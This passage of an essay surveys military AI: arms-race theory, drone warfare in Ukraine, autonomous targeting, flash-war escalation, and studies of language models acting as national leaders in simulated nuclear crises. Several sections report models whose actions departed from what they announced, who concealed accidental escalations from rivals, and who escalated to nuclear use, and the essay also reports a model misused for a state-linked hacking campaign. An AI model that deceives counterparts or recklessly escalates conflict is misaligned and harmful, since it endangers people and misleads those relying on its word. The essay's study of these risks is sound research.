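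*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) objects that AI competition, unlike a race, has no finish line, but the naval race before 1914 had none either, and Wallace's definition does not require one. The paper's stronger objection is that knowledge about AI leaks, so a leader who speeds up may also speed up its rivals. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it kept the method secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own version four months later. HMS *Dreadnought* had a similar effect in 1906. Such leaks shorten a lead without necessarily discouraging anyone from seeking one, and in the naval case they made the race closer.

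Arbel and Tokson also worry that calling military AI an arms race could make it one, because each side sees the other's investment as aggression. They quote US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who said that military AI would be a race and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want. Scharre also worries that people who believe they are in a race will skip tests. He gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme cut these tests because of a funding deadline, even though no rival was building a competing aircraft, and fear of a Chinese lead could well lead to similar cuts.

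### Drones in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine come much closer to an arms race in machines. President Vladimir Putin said that Russian forces received about 140,000 drones in 2023 and that the country made more than 1.5 million in 2024. Ukraine's defence ministry bought about 1.5 million small attack drones in 2024 and planned to buy 4.5 million in 2025. Both governments have reasons to exaggerate, but output clearly rose enormously.

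Russia's and Ukraine's military budgets would have passed Wallace's growth test in 2023, when spending rose by 24 percent in Russia and 51 percent in Ukraine, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. They would have failed it in 2024 because Ukraine was already spending about a third of its national output on the war, so its total hardly grew, even as it bought far more drones than before. A test of total spending can miss a race in one type of weapon, particularly a cheap one.

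The competition has gone through several rounds. In 2022 both armies flew small commercial drones by radio, and both learned to jam the signal. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research organisation, estimated in May 2023 that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to jamming. Drone makers switched to new radio frequencies, and both armies learned to jam those too. Jamming also made satellite-guided weapons less effective. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that the efficiency of the American Excalibur artillery shell fell from 70 percent when Ukraine first used it to 6 percent six weeks later.

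Fibre-optic control removed the need for a radio signal. The drone unwinds a thin glass cable as it flies, and the operator steers through it. Ukrainian troops found the first Russian drones of this kind in the spring of 2024, and that autumn Russia used them heavily against Ukrainian supply routes in Russia's Kursk region. Ukraine did not have large numbers of its own until 2025. The cable adds weight, limits range and can snag on trees, but jamming has no effect on the drone, so soldiers hung nets over roads, carried shotguns, and tried to find and kill the operators.

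Onboard guidance is another way to get round jamming. The operator picks a target on the screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last few hundred metres, even if the signal drops. Kateryna Bondar reported in a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10 to 20 percent to 70 to 80 percent. If that is right, a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. However, the figures do not come from a controlled trial, and units may save their expensive guided drones for the best opportunities. Watling and Reynolds found in early 2025 that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's small attack drones, few of which had the new guidance, still failed to reach their targets.

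Interceptor drones have brought machines into direct combat with each other. Russia has fired Iranian-designed Shahed drones at Ukrainian cities since September 2022, and it launched about 800 drones and decoys on one night in September 2025. Ukraine could not spend a missile worth millions of dollars on each one, so it began to mass-produce small, fast drones that ram the attackers and cost a few thousand dollars apiece. In July 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky set a goal of producing 1,000 a day. Russia has since used more jet-powered attack drones, which are harder to catch.

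How long a cycle lasts depends on what has to change. A new frequency or jammer could lose its value within weeks. New kinds of drone took longer, and Ukraine needed most of a year to match Russia's fibre-optic drones in quantity. That was still faster than the naval race, in which Germany's first battleship of the new type entered service almost three years after *Dreadnought*. In both cases engineers and soldiers did the adapting, not the drones themselves.

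*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) uses the drone war to illustrate competitive pressure in situations where everyone would be better off if everyone held back. Ukraine probably does not see it that way. It has fewer soldiers than Russia and has often been short of shells, and drones have helped it make up for both. It might well prefer a war in which both sides have millions of drones to one in which neither has any.

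So far the drones seem to have helped whichever side is defending on land. Scharre told Rodriguez that the front has become static partly because drones overhead can see an attacker gathering troops. At sea, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on explosive drone boats that sank or damaged warships worth hundreds of millions and largely neutralised Russia's Black Sea fleet. In Jervis's terms, the same technology can favour defence in one place and make expensive forces vulnerable in another.

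Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* that smaller wars speed up military competition between great powers by testing AI in combat and spreading what works. They consider arms race dynamics already observable and describe an exchange of knowledge among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Their evidence concerns the direction of the effect, not its size. A spending test would detect such an effect only after countries had placed orders based on these lessons.

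### Who picks the target

Drones in Ukraine use autonomy mostly for flying. Some long-range drones navigate by comparing the ground below with stored images when jamming blocks satellite navigation. Others steer themselves through the final approach after an operator has chosen the target. Neither ability makes a drone an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person still selects the target.

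Drones that choose their own targets exist, but they appear to be a small minority. In 2023 the Ukrainian makers of the Saker Scout drone said it had carried out a few strikes without an operator. In 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, that uses onboard AI to search for and select targets. Arbel and Tokson write that Ukraine and Russia both deploy drones able to find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Their claim is about what some drones can do, so it is compatible with Scharre's observation in October 2025 that people were steering most drones.

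*Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (McAuliffe, 2026) warns that battlefield incentives could remove humans from targeting completely, though the photograph published with it shows a Ukrainian soldier still steering an interceptor by remote control that September. One practical obstacle to full autonomy is that the two armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a program that recognises a tank may not be able to tell which side it belongs to. Interceptors avoid much of this difficulty because a Shahed drone heading for Kyiv is unlikely to be friendly. It also has nobody on board. Full autonomy may well become common in interceptors first, as it did decades ago in ships' defences against missiles.

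Militaries are under pressure to hand more decisions to machines, partly because of jamming and partly because of the speed of combat. Meanwhile, diplomats have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for years without producing a treaty.

### Whether machines remove the brakes

Leaders may hesitate less to send machines into battle than to send soldiers. American drone strikes give this some support. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted 57 American strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia under President George W. Bush and 563 under President Barack Obama, most of them by drones. In 2011 the Obama administration told Congress that its air operations in Libya did not amount to "hostilities" requiring approval, partly because American forces ran little risk of casualties. But drones improved greatly over those years, and some strikes probably replaced riskier raids. We cannot tell from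 these counts how many of the targets the United States would have left alone without drones.

Starting a fight and escalating one are different decisions, however, and drones may make escalation less likely. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg put national security professionals through the same crisis, except that the enemy shot down a drone in some games and a crewed aircraft in others. Players who had lost only a drone retaliated less, and a survey experiment had similar results. With nobody dead or captured, the players had less reason to be angry and less need to show that they would protect their people.

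A real crisis went much as the wargames would suggest. In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iran and then called them off, saying that an estimated 150 deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. Six months later a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and the United States bombed the militia it held responsible. A crowd then attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, and within days the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani.

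The death of a crew makes retaliation more likely, but leaders can still decide that a war would be worse. When North Korea shot down an American surveillance plane in 1969, killing all 31 people on board, President Richard Nixon did not retaliate.

An Iranian commander said of the 2019 incident that his forces could also have shot down a crewed American aircraft nearby but chose not to. If attackers think drones are safer to shoot at, they will shoot at more of them. Suppose the loss of a drone is a quarter as likely to bring retaliation as the loss of a crewed aircraft. There would then be less retaliation overall if drones were shot down three times as often as crewed aircraft would be, but more if they were shot down five times as often. Lin-Greenberg's games began after the aircraft had gone down, so they measured the response to each loss and not the number of losses.

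The restraint also depends on machines attacking other machines rather than people. Drones have killed and wounded a very large number of people in Ukraine, and there is little sign that replacing pilots with operators has made either government more forgiving. Russia has lost hundreds of thousands of soldiers without ending its invasion. Casualties were never a reliable check on war, at least for a government that can suppress protest and pay recruits well. Replacing soldiers with machines would weaken that check most where it is strongest, which is probably in democracies fighting over something their voters care little about.

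Soldiers can also stop a war by refusing to fight it. In October 1918 German naval commanders planned a last battle against the British fleet, although the government was already seeking an armistice. Sailors on several of the battleships that Tirpitz had spent two decades building refused to sail. The operation collapsed, and the mutiny grew into the revolution that brought down the Kaiser. An uncrewed fleet would have sailed if its operators and commanders had obeyed the order, and they would have been far fewer than the sailors.

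## Fighting faster than people can decide

Commanders could still call back an uncrewed fleet if they had time, but a common argument about military AI is that they won't. The side that reacts faster in combat tends to win, so each side hands more decisions to machines, even if it would rather not, until the decisions come faster than people can review them. The two sides' machines, each following its own rules, could then turn an incident into a war that neither government wanted.

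This prospect has several names. John Allen, a retired US Marine general, and Amir Husain, who ran an AI company, wrote about "hyperwar" in a naval journal in 2017, according to C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017). In *AI Will Change War* (2021), they describe it as conflict so automated that people would eventually control few of the decisions. Scharre reports in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* that some Chinese scholars write of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat becomes too fast for people to make the decisions. He also uses "flash war", after the sudden crashes that trading programs can cause in stock markets. Allen and Husain mostly want the United States to prepare for hyperwar, while Scharre wants governments to avoid it.

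### Where speed wins

Speed decides some fights. A missile that skims the sea at 300 metres a second comes over a warship's horizon roughly 27 kilometres away and arrives about 90 seconds later. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer needs 20 seconds to approve a shot at each one, the approvals take 160 seconds. Navies have therefore had defences with an automatic mode since at least the 1980s.

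Removing the operator also helps in the air. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that a remotely controlled aircraft can take up to a few seconds to react because a signal has to travel to its operator and back. An autonomous aircraft avoids this delay and can also make turns that would injure a pilot.

In these cases the right response is fairly obvious and the only difficulty is making it in time. In much of war, the right response is harder to identify. A faster program doesn't help an army that cannot tell whether a truck is carrying shells or refugees, and a quick mistake can be worse than taking longer to get the answer right. In 2003 American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three airmen on their own side.

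### The race in trading

Financial markets offer the best measurements of a race in machine speed. Futures contracts on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, trade in Chicago, and a fund that tracks the same index trades in New York. When the price moves in Chicago, the New York price is briefly out of date, and the trader whose order arrives there first can trade at the old price.

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) measured how long these openings lasted. The median fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 milliseconds in 2011, but their profitability stayed constant, according to a Richmond Fed summary. In 2010 one company finished a straighter cable between the two cities, at a reported cost of $300 million, to cut the round trip from 16 milliseconds to 13. Microwave links were soon faster. The spending changed who won the profits but did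 not increase them.

By 2015 the margins were far smaller. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained nine weeks of messages from the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, which ordinary market data leave out. They found about 537 races a day in each of the 100 largest companies' shares. The winner most often beat the next trader by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winning message arrived second, and random delays in the exchange's computers put it ahead. The average race was worth only about £2, but races made up over a fifth of trading in these shares. They estimated the total at stake in the world's stock markets at around $5 billion a year.

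This supports the claim that competition can push machines far beyond human speed even when the competitors as a group gain nothing. But most investors never tried to compete on speed, because being slower cost them only about £50 for every £1 million they traded. Six firms won 82 percent of the London races. A navy that is slower than its enemy may lose its ships, so the pressure to get faster could be much stronger in war. However, the London study counts only trading opportunities so "mechanical and obvious" that taking them is mainly a contest of speed, and few military decisions fit that description.

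### Pressure to automate

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, described the military version of this pressure in 2016. He said the United States would let machines make lethal decisions only where events moved too fast for people to react, as in electronic warfare, but conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force it to reconsider. He also asked how the country should respond if an enemy's machines could make decisions faster, "even if they're bad".

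Governments say they want speed. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) reports that China and Russia aim to begin major automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030. In January 2026 Hegseth told an audience at a SpaceX site in Texas to "accelerate like hell", according to Ved Shinde in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*. Some of this urgency may rest on hype. A RAND commentary (2020) argues that exaggerated forecasts, such as Putin's remark that the leader in AI will rule the world, have too much influence on the debate.

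But automation does not have to remove people from decisions. Shinde says that Maven, an American system that helps officers find targets, makes targeting decisions ten times faster, though people still make them. Altmann and Sauer grant that machines could destroy their own side's forces faster than anyone could intervene, which gives armed forces a selfish reason to keep people involved. The Belfer Center at Harvard judges that the fully autonomous weapons planned for the defence of Taiwan will not be ready for at least five years. It also expects senior American officials to limit the weapons' use in a Chinese blockade because of the risk of escalation. Soviet leaders showed similar caution when they turned down a fully automatic Dead Hand.

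Scharre told Rodriguez that he expects the shift to take decades and to depend on what works in battle. If so, the pressure will be weakest in peacetime, when nobody knows which systems work, and strongest during a war, when there is the least time to test them.

### What people can still review

People can still control a war when they cannot approve each shot. The officer on the warship cannot approve eight interceptions in 90 seconds but can decide beforehand to switch on the automatic mode and limit it to objects that fly like missiles. Scharre compares the commander of a future swarm to a coach on the sidelines, who can change the plan but cannot direct each move.

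Supervision of this kind works well if the commander can foresee what the machines will meet. A ship's defences fire at fast, uncrewed objects, so a mistake usually wastes a missile, though it can also kill the passengers of an airliner. It is harder to foresee what a swarm will meet when it patrols near an enemy swarm. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together in a crisis, each programmed to react within a fraction of a second to signs of attack, because a swarm that waits may not survive. Although people would have decided to send the swarms, a glint of sunlight or a malfunction could set off shooting that nobody had decided to start.

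The same kind of sun glint misled Soviet satellites in 1983, when a duty officer had minutes to doubt the warning. Altmann and Sauer object to autonomous weapons mainly because the pursuit of speed removes this time for doubt. They add that cheap swarms could make a deliberate surprise attack more attractive, because swarms are hard to stop and put none of the attacker's soldiers at risk.

### Escalation that nobody programmed

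Altmann and Sauer give a simple example of runaway interaction from Amazon, where two booksellers' pricing programs drove an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the rules. Once a day, one program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other set its price at about 1.2706 times the first's. Each full round multiplied the price by 1.268, so a $100 book would pass $23.7 million after about 52 rounds. Each rule was harmless alone, but together they were unstable for the same reason Richardson's equations are when each round of reactions is larger than the last. Nobody bought the book, and one of the sellers eventually noticed.

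The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved many more programs and real money. At 2:32 p.m., on a day when share prices had already fallen sharply, an investment firm began selling 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, the firm's program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

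High-frequency traders bought some of the first contracts, but they make money by reselling quickly and avoid holding much. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, the short-term traders they studied never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, less than a tenth of what the program was trying to sell. Soon the high-frequency traders were largely passing contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The selling program was set to sell more when trading was heavy. At its 9 percent rate, those 27,000 contracts alone could have led it to sell as many as 2,400 more.

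By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. Orders to buy had fallen to less than 1 percent of their level that morning. Share indices fell by a further 5 to 6 percent within minutes, according to the official summary reprinted in the blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

At 2:45:28 the Chicago exchange's computers automatically halted trading in the contract for five seconds, as they do when a chain of waiting orders is about to push the price outside a set range. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the halt. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the halt with giving buyers time to return. The contract reopened with an auction at 2:45:33. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that the price soon began to recover, even though the program went on selling until 2:51.

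The trouble in individual shares lasted longer. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels, and the exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders did not change their behaviour when prices collapsed. Their programs were working normally, and the crash came from the way ordinary strategies combined. This is the best evidence that fast systems can produce a result nobody chose. However, a London trader, Navinder Sarao, later pleaded guilty to misleading other traders' programs with fake orders, including on the day of the crash, and experts disagree about how much this contributed. An enemy in wartime would have every reason to try similar deception.

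### No referee and no refunds

The halt worked because the exchange could stop everyone at once. Five seconds gives people little time to think, but it is at least half a million times the typical winning margin in the London races. It also helped that nothing had happened to the companies whose shares were falling. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought five seconds might be too short after major news. A pause between armies would likewise help much more after a false alarm than after a real attack.

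Nobody can impose a pause on warring states because, as Altmann and Sauer note, no authority stands above them as a regulator stands above traders. Two governments could agree in advance to pause, but a side that was winning would be tempted to continue, and neither could be sure that the other had stopped. The sinking of a ship also can't be reversed the way a trade can be cancelled.

Markets also have common rules, which a regulator can rewrite to remove the reward for speed. Budish and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then process them together, so that arriving a millionth of a second sooner would rarely matter. In a letter to the American futures regulator, they add that traders would no longer gain by making their programs faster at the expense of reliability. Nobody can impose a similar delay on incoming missiles.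 Opposing military programs also interact for the first time in combat, whereas trading programs interact every day.

Physical war has delays that markets lack, because weapons have to move, reload and wait for supplies. A swarm that uses up its ammunition in ten minutes may need hours to get more, and commanders can use that time to find out what happened. A flash war between fleets would therefore probably come in bursts. Geography can also limit weapons. *Aquatic Tiger* (Garlauskas, 2026) describes a 2026 wargame about Taiwan in which long-range underwater drones were useful but not decisive, and were vulnerable in the shallow, narrow waters of the Taiwan Strait.

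One burst could still start a war. If it killed several hundred sailors, both governments would have time to think, but the fighting would already have begun and they would be deciding whether to retaliate.

### The RAND wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a 2020 RAND report by Yuna Wong and colleagues, describes a wargame about these questions. In the scenario, China was dominant in East Asia, and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. All of them had AI and autonomous weapons. Junichi Fukuda describes the moves in an article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation.

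China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States responded with a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from the central AI system advising China's forces, but the carrier was so old-fashioned that this made little difference. American and Japanese ships then exercised near disputed islands with their missile defences set to fully automatic, and China only watched. China next followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, which baffled the Americans.

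When the blockade failed, China moved to submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. It also shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths in the game. China fired missiles at the allied fleet, causing casualties, and declared victory when the fleet withdrew. The American players said they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers next.

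RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. Fukuda's account of the moves suggests that other causes mattered at least as much. The Americans did not understand why an AI would recommend blockading one port, and the Chinese players may have thought that sinking empty ships was safe. Wong says in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". But human players decided to sink a crewed submarine, and they had time to consider it. One game also cannot show how often such a crisis would get out of control.

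RAND's more useful judgment may be that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines face the danger, as was mostly true of the allies. RAND reasoned that people can stop to think and that losing a machine provokes less retaliation, as Lin-Greenberg's games also suggested. It judged escalation more likely when machines decide and people are in the line of fire, as with China's submarine. The safer arrangement had a drawback in the game, since the allies spent much of it reacting to China.

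The players also switched their machines to greater autonomy to signal resolve. RAND expected machines to be poor at interpreting such signals, particularly attempts to calm things down. Breaking Defense (2024) reported that the experts in a later game, run by two American research institutions, wanted Washington to take the lead on rules for how uncrewed vessels and aircraft should avoid collisions with Chinese ones.

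### Red lines in software

Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, imagine how automatic responses could lead to a much larger disaster. In their scenario, states program their "red lines" into border fleets of tens of millions of drones, and leaders tighten the rules to look tough in negotiations. One violation triggers a counterattack, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the exchange escalates until nearly everyone is dead.

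The scenario depends on leaders leaving the rules in force while the disaster unfolds. Critch and Tsimerman suggest that leaders would do this because they would fear looking weak and would find the process hard to reverse. That is plausible for the first few clashes, but much less so after a city was lost, unless everything happened within hours. The scenario is most useful as a reason not to let one automatic response set off a larger one.

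A threat to fire automatically might also prevent a clash. Shinde describes a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, in which the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 fire automatically on any vessel that crosses the line. Soviet captains who believed this might have been more likely to turn back. But Soviet leaders might have thought the threat was a bluff, and the ships might have fired by accident.

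### Conflict in software

Scharre expects AI to spread fastest in cyberattacks because they do not have to wait for ships or ammunition. Recent evidence supports this. In a 2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43. That November, the AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations, with people stepping in at only a few points. By late 2026, AI tools were finding flaws faster than software maintainers could fix them.

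Attack and defence have therefore not sped up equally. A program can find and fix a flaw in minutes, but a hospital or power company may take weeks to install the fix because it has to check that nothing else will break. As in the model of delayed reactions, speeding up only part of a system causes trouble.

Fast attacks have not yet led to fast wars. In June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a destructive program apparently aimed at Ukraine. It spread around the world within hours, much as a flash war might spread beyond its original target, and the White House later put the damage at about $10 billion. But the American and British governments did not publicly blame Russia until February 2018, and they responded with statements and sanctions. People still decided how to respond, and no system had been set up to counterattack automatically.

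Scharre points out that people have so far written the new versions of malicious programs. As defenders fought Conficker, a worm that infected millions of computers starting in 2008, programmers designed each of its several variants. The makers of an attack that could rewrite itself would be less able to predict where it would stop.

### How speed could steady a crisis

Faster machines can also give leaders more time. Suppose missiles would land in 15 minutes and analysts need 10 to check a warning. The leader then has 5 minutes to decide. If software can do the same check in 1 minute, the leader has 14. A reliable automatic defence could also help, because a commander who expects to survive the first attack can wait before responding. Machines do not panic, and advocates of autonomous weapons argue that a robot could hold its fire longer than a frightened soldier because it has no instinct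 to protect itself.

Better surveillance also makes surprise harder. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States watched the build-up by satellite and other means and warned its allies. The warnings did not prevent the war, but they gave governments time to prepare their response. Scharre thinks AI could make such warnings more common and so reduce the temptation to attack by surprise.

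Warning software is hard to trust, however, because surprise attacks are too rare to provide much data for training or testing it. The reports fed into it can also be wrong, and processing them faster does not correct them. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a computer system called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American attack from signs such as the stockpiling of blood. According to Scharre, KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they sent in many bad ones.

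There is also some doubt that a rival's AI affects a crisis much. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, which draws on crisis games, found that the balance of AI capabilities was unlikely to change players' estimates of the risk of escalation. This finding concerns the risks people perceive, so it may not apply to a flash war, which would come from something they had failed to anticipate.

Horowitz lists speed among the dangers in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, but argues that stability between nuclear powers depends fundamentally on whether each could still retaliate after being attacked. A country with missiles on hidden submarines does not have to respond within seconds, however fast the enemy's machines are. Altmann and Sauer worry that autonomous weapons could eventually track those submarines. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to hurry even if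 the submarines were safe.

All of this concerns machines used as weapons, where the danger is that human judgement cannot keep up. If the machines were themselves the warring parties, they could deliberate at their own speed. To a system that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a missile's half-hour flight would seem to last about three weeks. Two such systems could use that time to check a warning or negotiate.

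## How AI models behave as rival leaders in simulated crises

Whether two such systems would use that time to negotiate depends partly on how warlike they are. Nobody can test a superintelligence, but since 2024 researchers have been putting large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in charge of imaginary countries in a crisis. The results also matter for machines as weapons, because armed forces have begun to use these models for analysis, and bad advice can help start a war even if people make every decision.

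### The first experiments

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, simulated eight nations, each led by its own copy of the same language model. They tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in three scenarios: an invasion, a cyberattack and a neutral start. Every model initially escalated in every scenario, and none later de-escalated, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), a partial replication. Violent moves were rarer than peaceful ones, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out, but most models occasionally made a sudden violent or even nuclear move, with no predictable pattern.

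The nations also built up arms against one another, so this experiment comes closer than the others to an arms race. However, a single model led all eight nations. In Richardson's equations that would make k equal to l, so if the model overreacts to a rival's arms, both sides overreact. Two governments that relied on the same AI adviser could have this problem too. Another model determined the outcome of each move, which is a weakness of the design. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, warns that such a referee can itself cause escalation by how it interprets ambiguous moves.

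*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared how national security experts and language models responded to the same fictional crisis between the United States and China, in which neither group had nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted too much when details of the scenario changed.

### Payne's nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in longer crises. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One power had better nuclear forces and the other had a larger army. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

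On every turn, each leader assesses the situation, forecasts the other's move, announces an intention, and then chooses an action, which can differ from the announcement. Both sides move at the same time, and neither learns what the other announced or did until afterwards.

The ladder has 30 options. Eight are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, and one returns all forces to where they started. Eleven are conventional, from diplomatic protests to all-out war. The other ten are nuclear, from announcing that nuclear weapons are under consideration to attacking the enemy's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 for surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but the models saw only the descriptions, not the scores.

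The side that takes the higher action gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Nuclear moves carry a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that raises the move by one to three rungs. Only the side that made the move knows the increase was accidental.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wins without a deadline** | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
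| **Wins with a deadline** | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| **All wins** | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |
| **Games in which it reached tactical nuclear use (450 or more)** | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| **Games in which it reached strategic nuclear threats (850 or more)** | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| **Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war (1,000)** | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The wins leave out the three games that models played against themselves.

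Nine of the games had no deadline except a limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the side holding more territory after 12 to 20 turns won. GPT-5.2 was the only model whose average move changed much between the two kinds of game. It reached the level of nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. All six of its wins came in deadline games. That would happen about 3 percent of the time if the wins had fallen at random among its twelve games, so luck is an unlikely explanation. But the deadline games also had different stories, some with much higher stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the effect of the deadline cannot be fully separated from that of the story.

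The models also differed in how reliably they did what they announced. Claude's milder moves roughly matched its announcements 84 percent of the time, but its nuclear moves usually went further than announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, and when its actions and announcements differed, it more often did less than it had threatened. In games without a deadline, its opponents learned that they could safely pressure it.

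Nuclear moves rarely made a rival back down. Opponents de-escalated on their next move 25 percent of the time after any nuclear move, including threats, and 18 percent of the time after one at the level of nuclear use. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. No model told its opponent that a move had been an accident, and opponents mistook the accidents for deliberate aggression.

### What the 95 percent counts

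Press reports differed on what the study's best-known figure, 95 percent, measured. *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) applied it to nuclear threats, while *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (Axios, 2026) applied it to the use of nuclear weapons. The paper contains both figures. At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in every game, and both sides did in 95 percent of games. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 20 of the 21 games, which is also 95 percent. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself, in which neither side went beyond the lowest nuclear rung in 40 turns.

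The figure for nuclear use is slightly too high because it counts every move that scored 450 or more, and two of the options in that range only threaten a strategic strike. Three times in the tournament, a leader made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the true number of games with nuclear use lies between 17 and 20. The count also includes moves whose scores accidents had raised.

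### One game near its deadline

In one scenario, each leader learns that the other side intends to overthrow their government. According to the briefing, the nuclear taboo "exists for good reason", but all options must be considered when the alternative is national annihilation. GPT-5.2 played this scenario against Gemini with a 20-turn deadline and was losing territory near the end.

| Turn | What GPT-5.2 announced | What it did |
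|---|---|---|
| **17** | Move tactical nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| **18** | Threaten the enemy's forces with nuclear weapons (350) | Launch a full-scale conventional assault (80) |
| **19** | Carry out several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same, but an accident turned it into all-out nuclear war (1,000) |

Before turn 19 of the simulated crisis, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 often threatened more than it carried out. Gemini also expected its own nuclear superiority to deter GPT-5.2, and it forecast an all-out conventional attack. GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was losing on the only measure that decided the game and that only one turn would be left after this one. It chose tactical strikes "strictly limited to military targets". An accident in the simulation then turned the strikes into an attack on the enemy's capital and population, and GPT-5.2 won.

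GPT-5.2 reached all-out war in two games, both times because an accident moved it up from a lower level of escalation. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once, on turn 4 of a scenario in which it had been briefed that hesitation meant annihilation and that success required "decisive nuclear action".

In Payne's game, mutual destruction happens only if both sides choose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launches alone can win. A real enemy with missiles on submarines would fire back. The game therefore leaves out the threat of retaliation, which is most of what has deterred nuclear powers since the 1950s.

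### What the rules rewarded

No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, which Payne finds alarming. But the side with the higher-scoring action gains territory, so a side that concedes loses ground unless its rival concedes even more. Even proposing a ceasefire scores below zero. A person or program trying to win had little reason to pick any of these options.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran a looser game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a border dispute. The players set their own aims and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons, the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The players used nuclear weapons only when that side was given the explicit objective of settling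 the dispute on its own terms.

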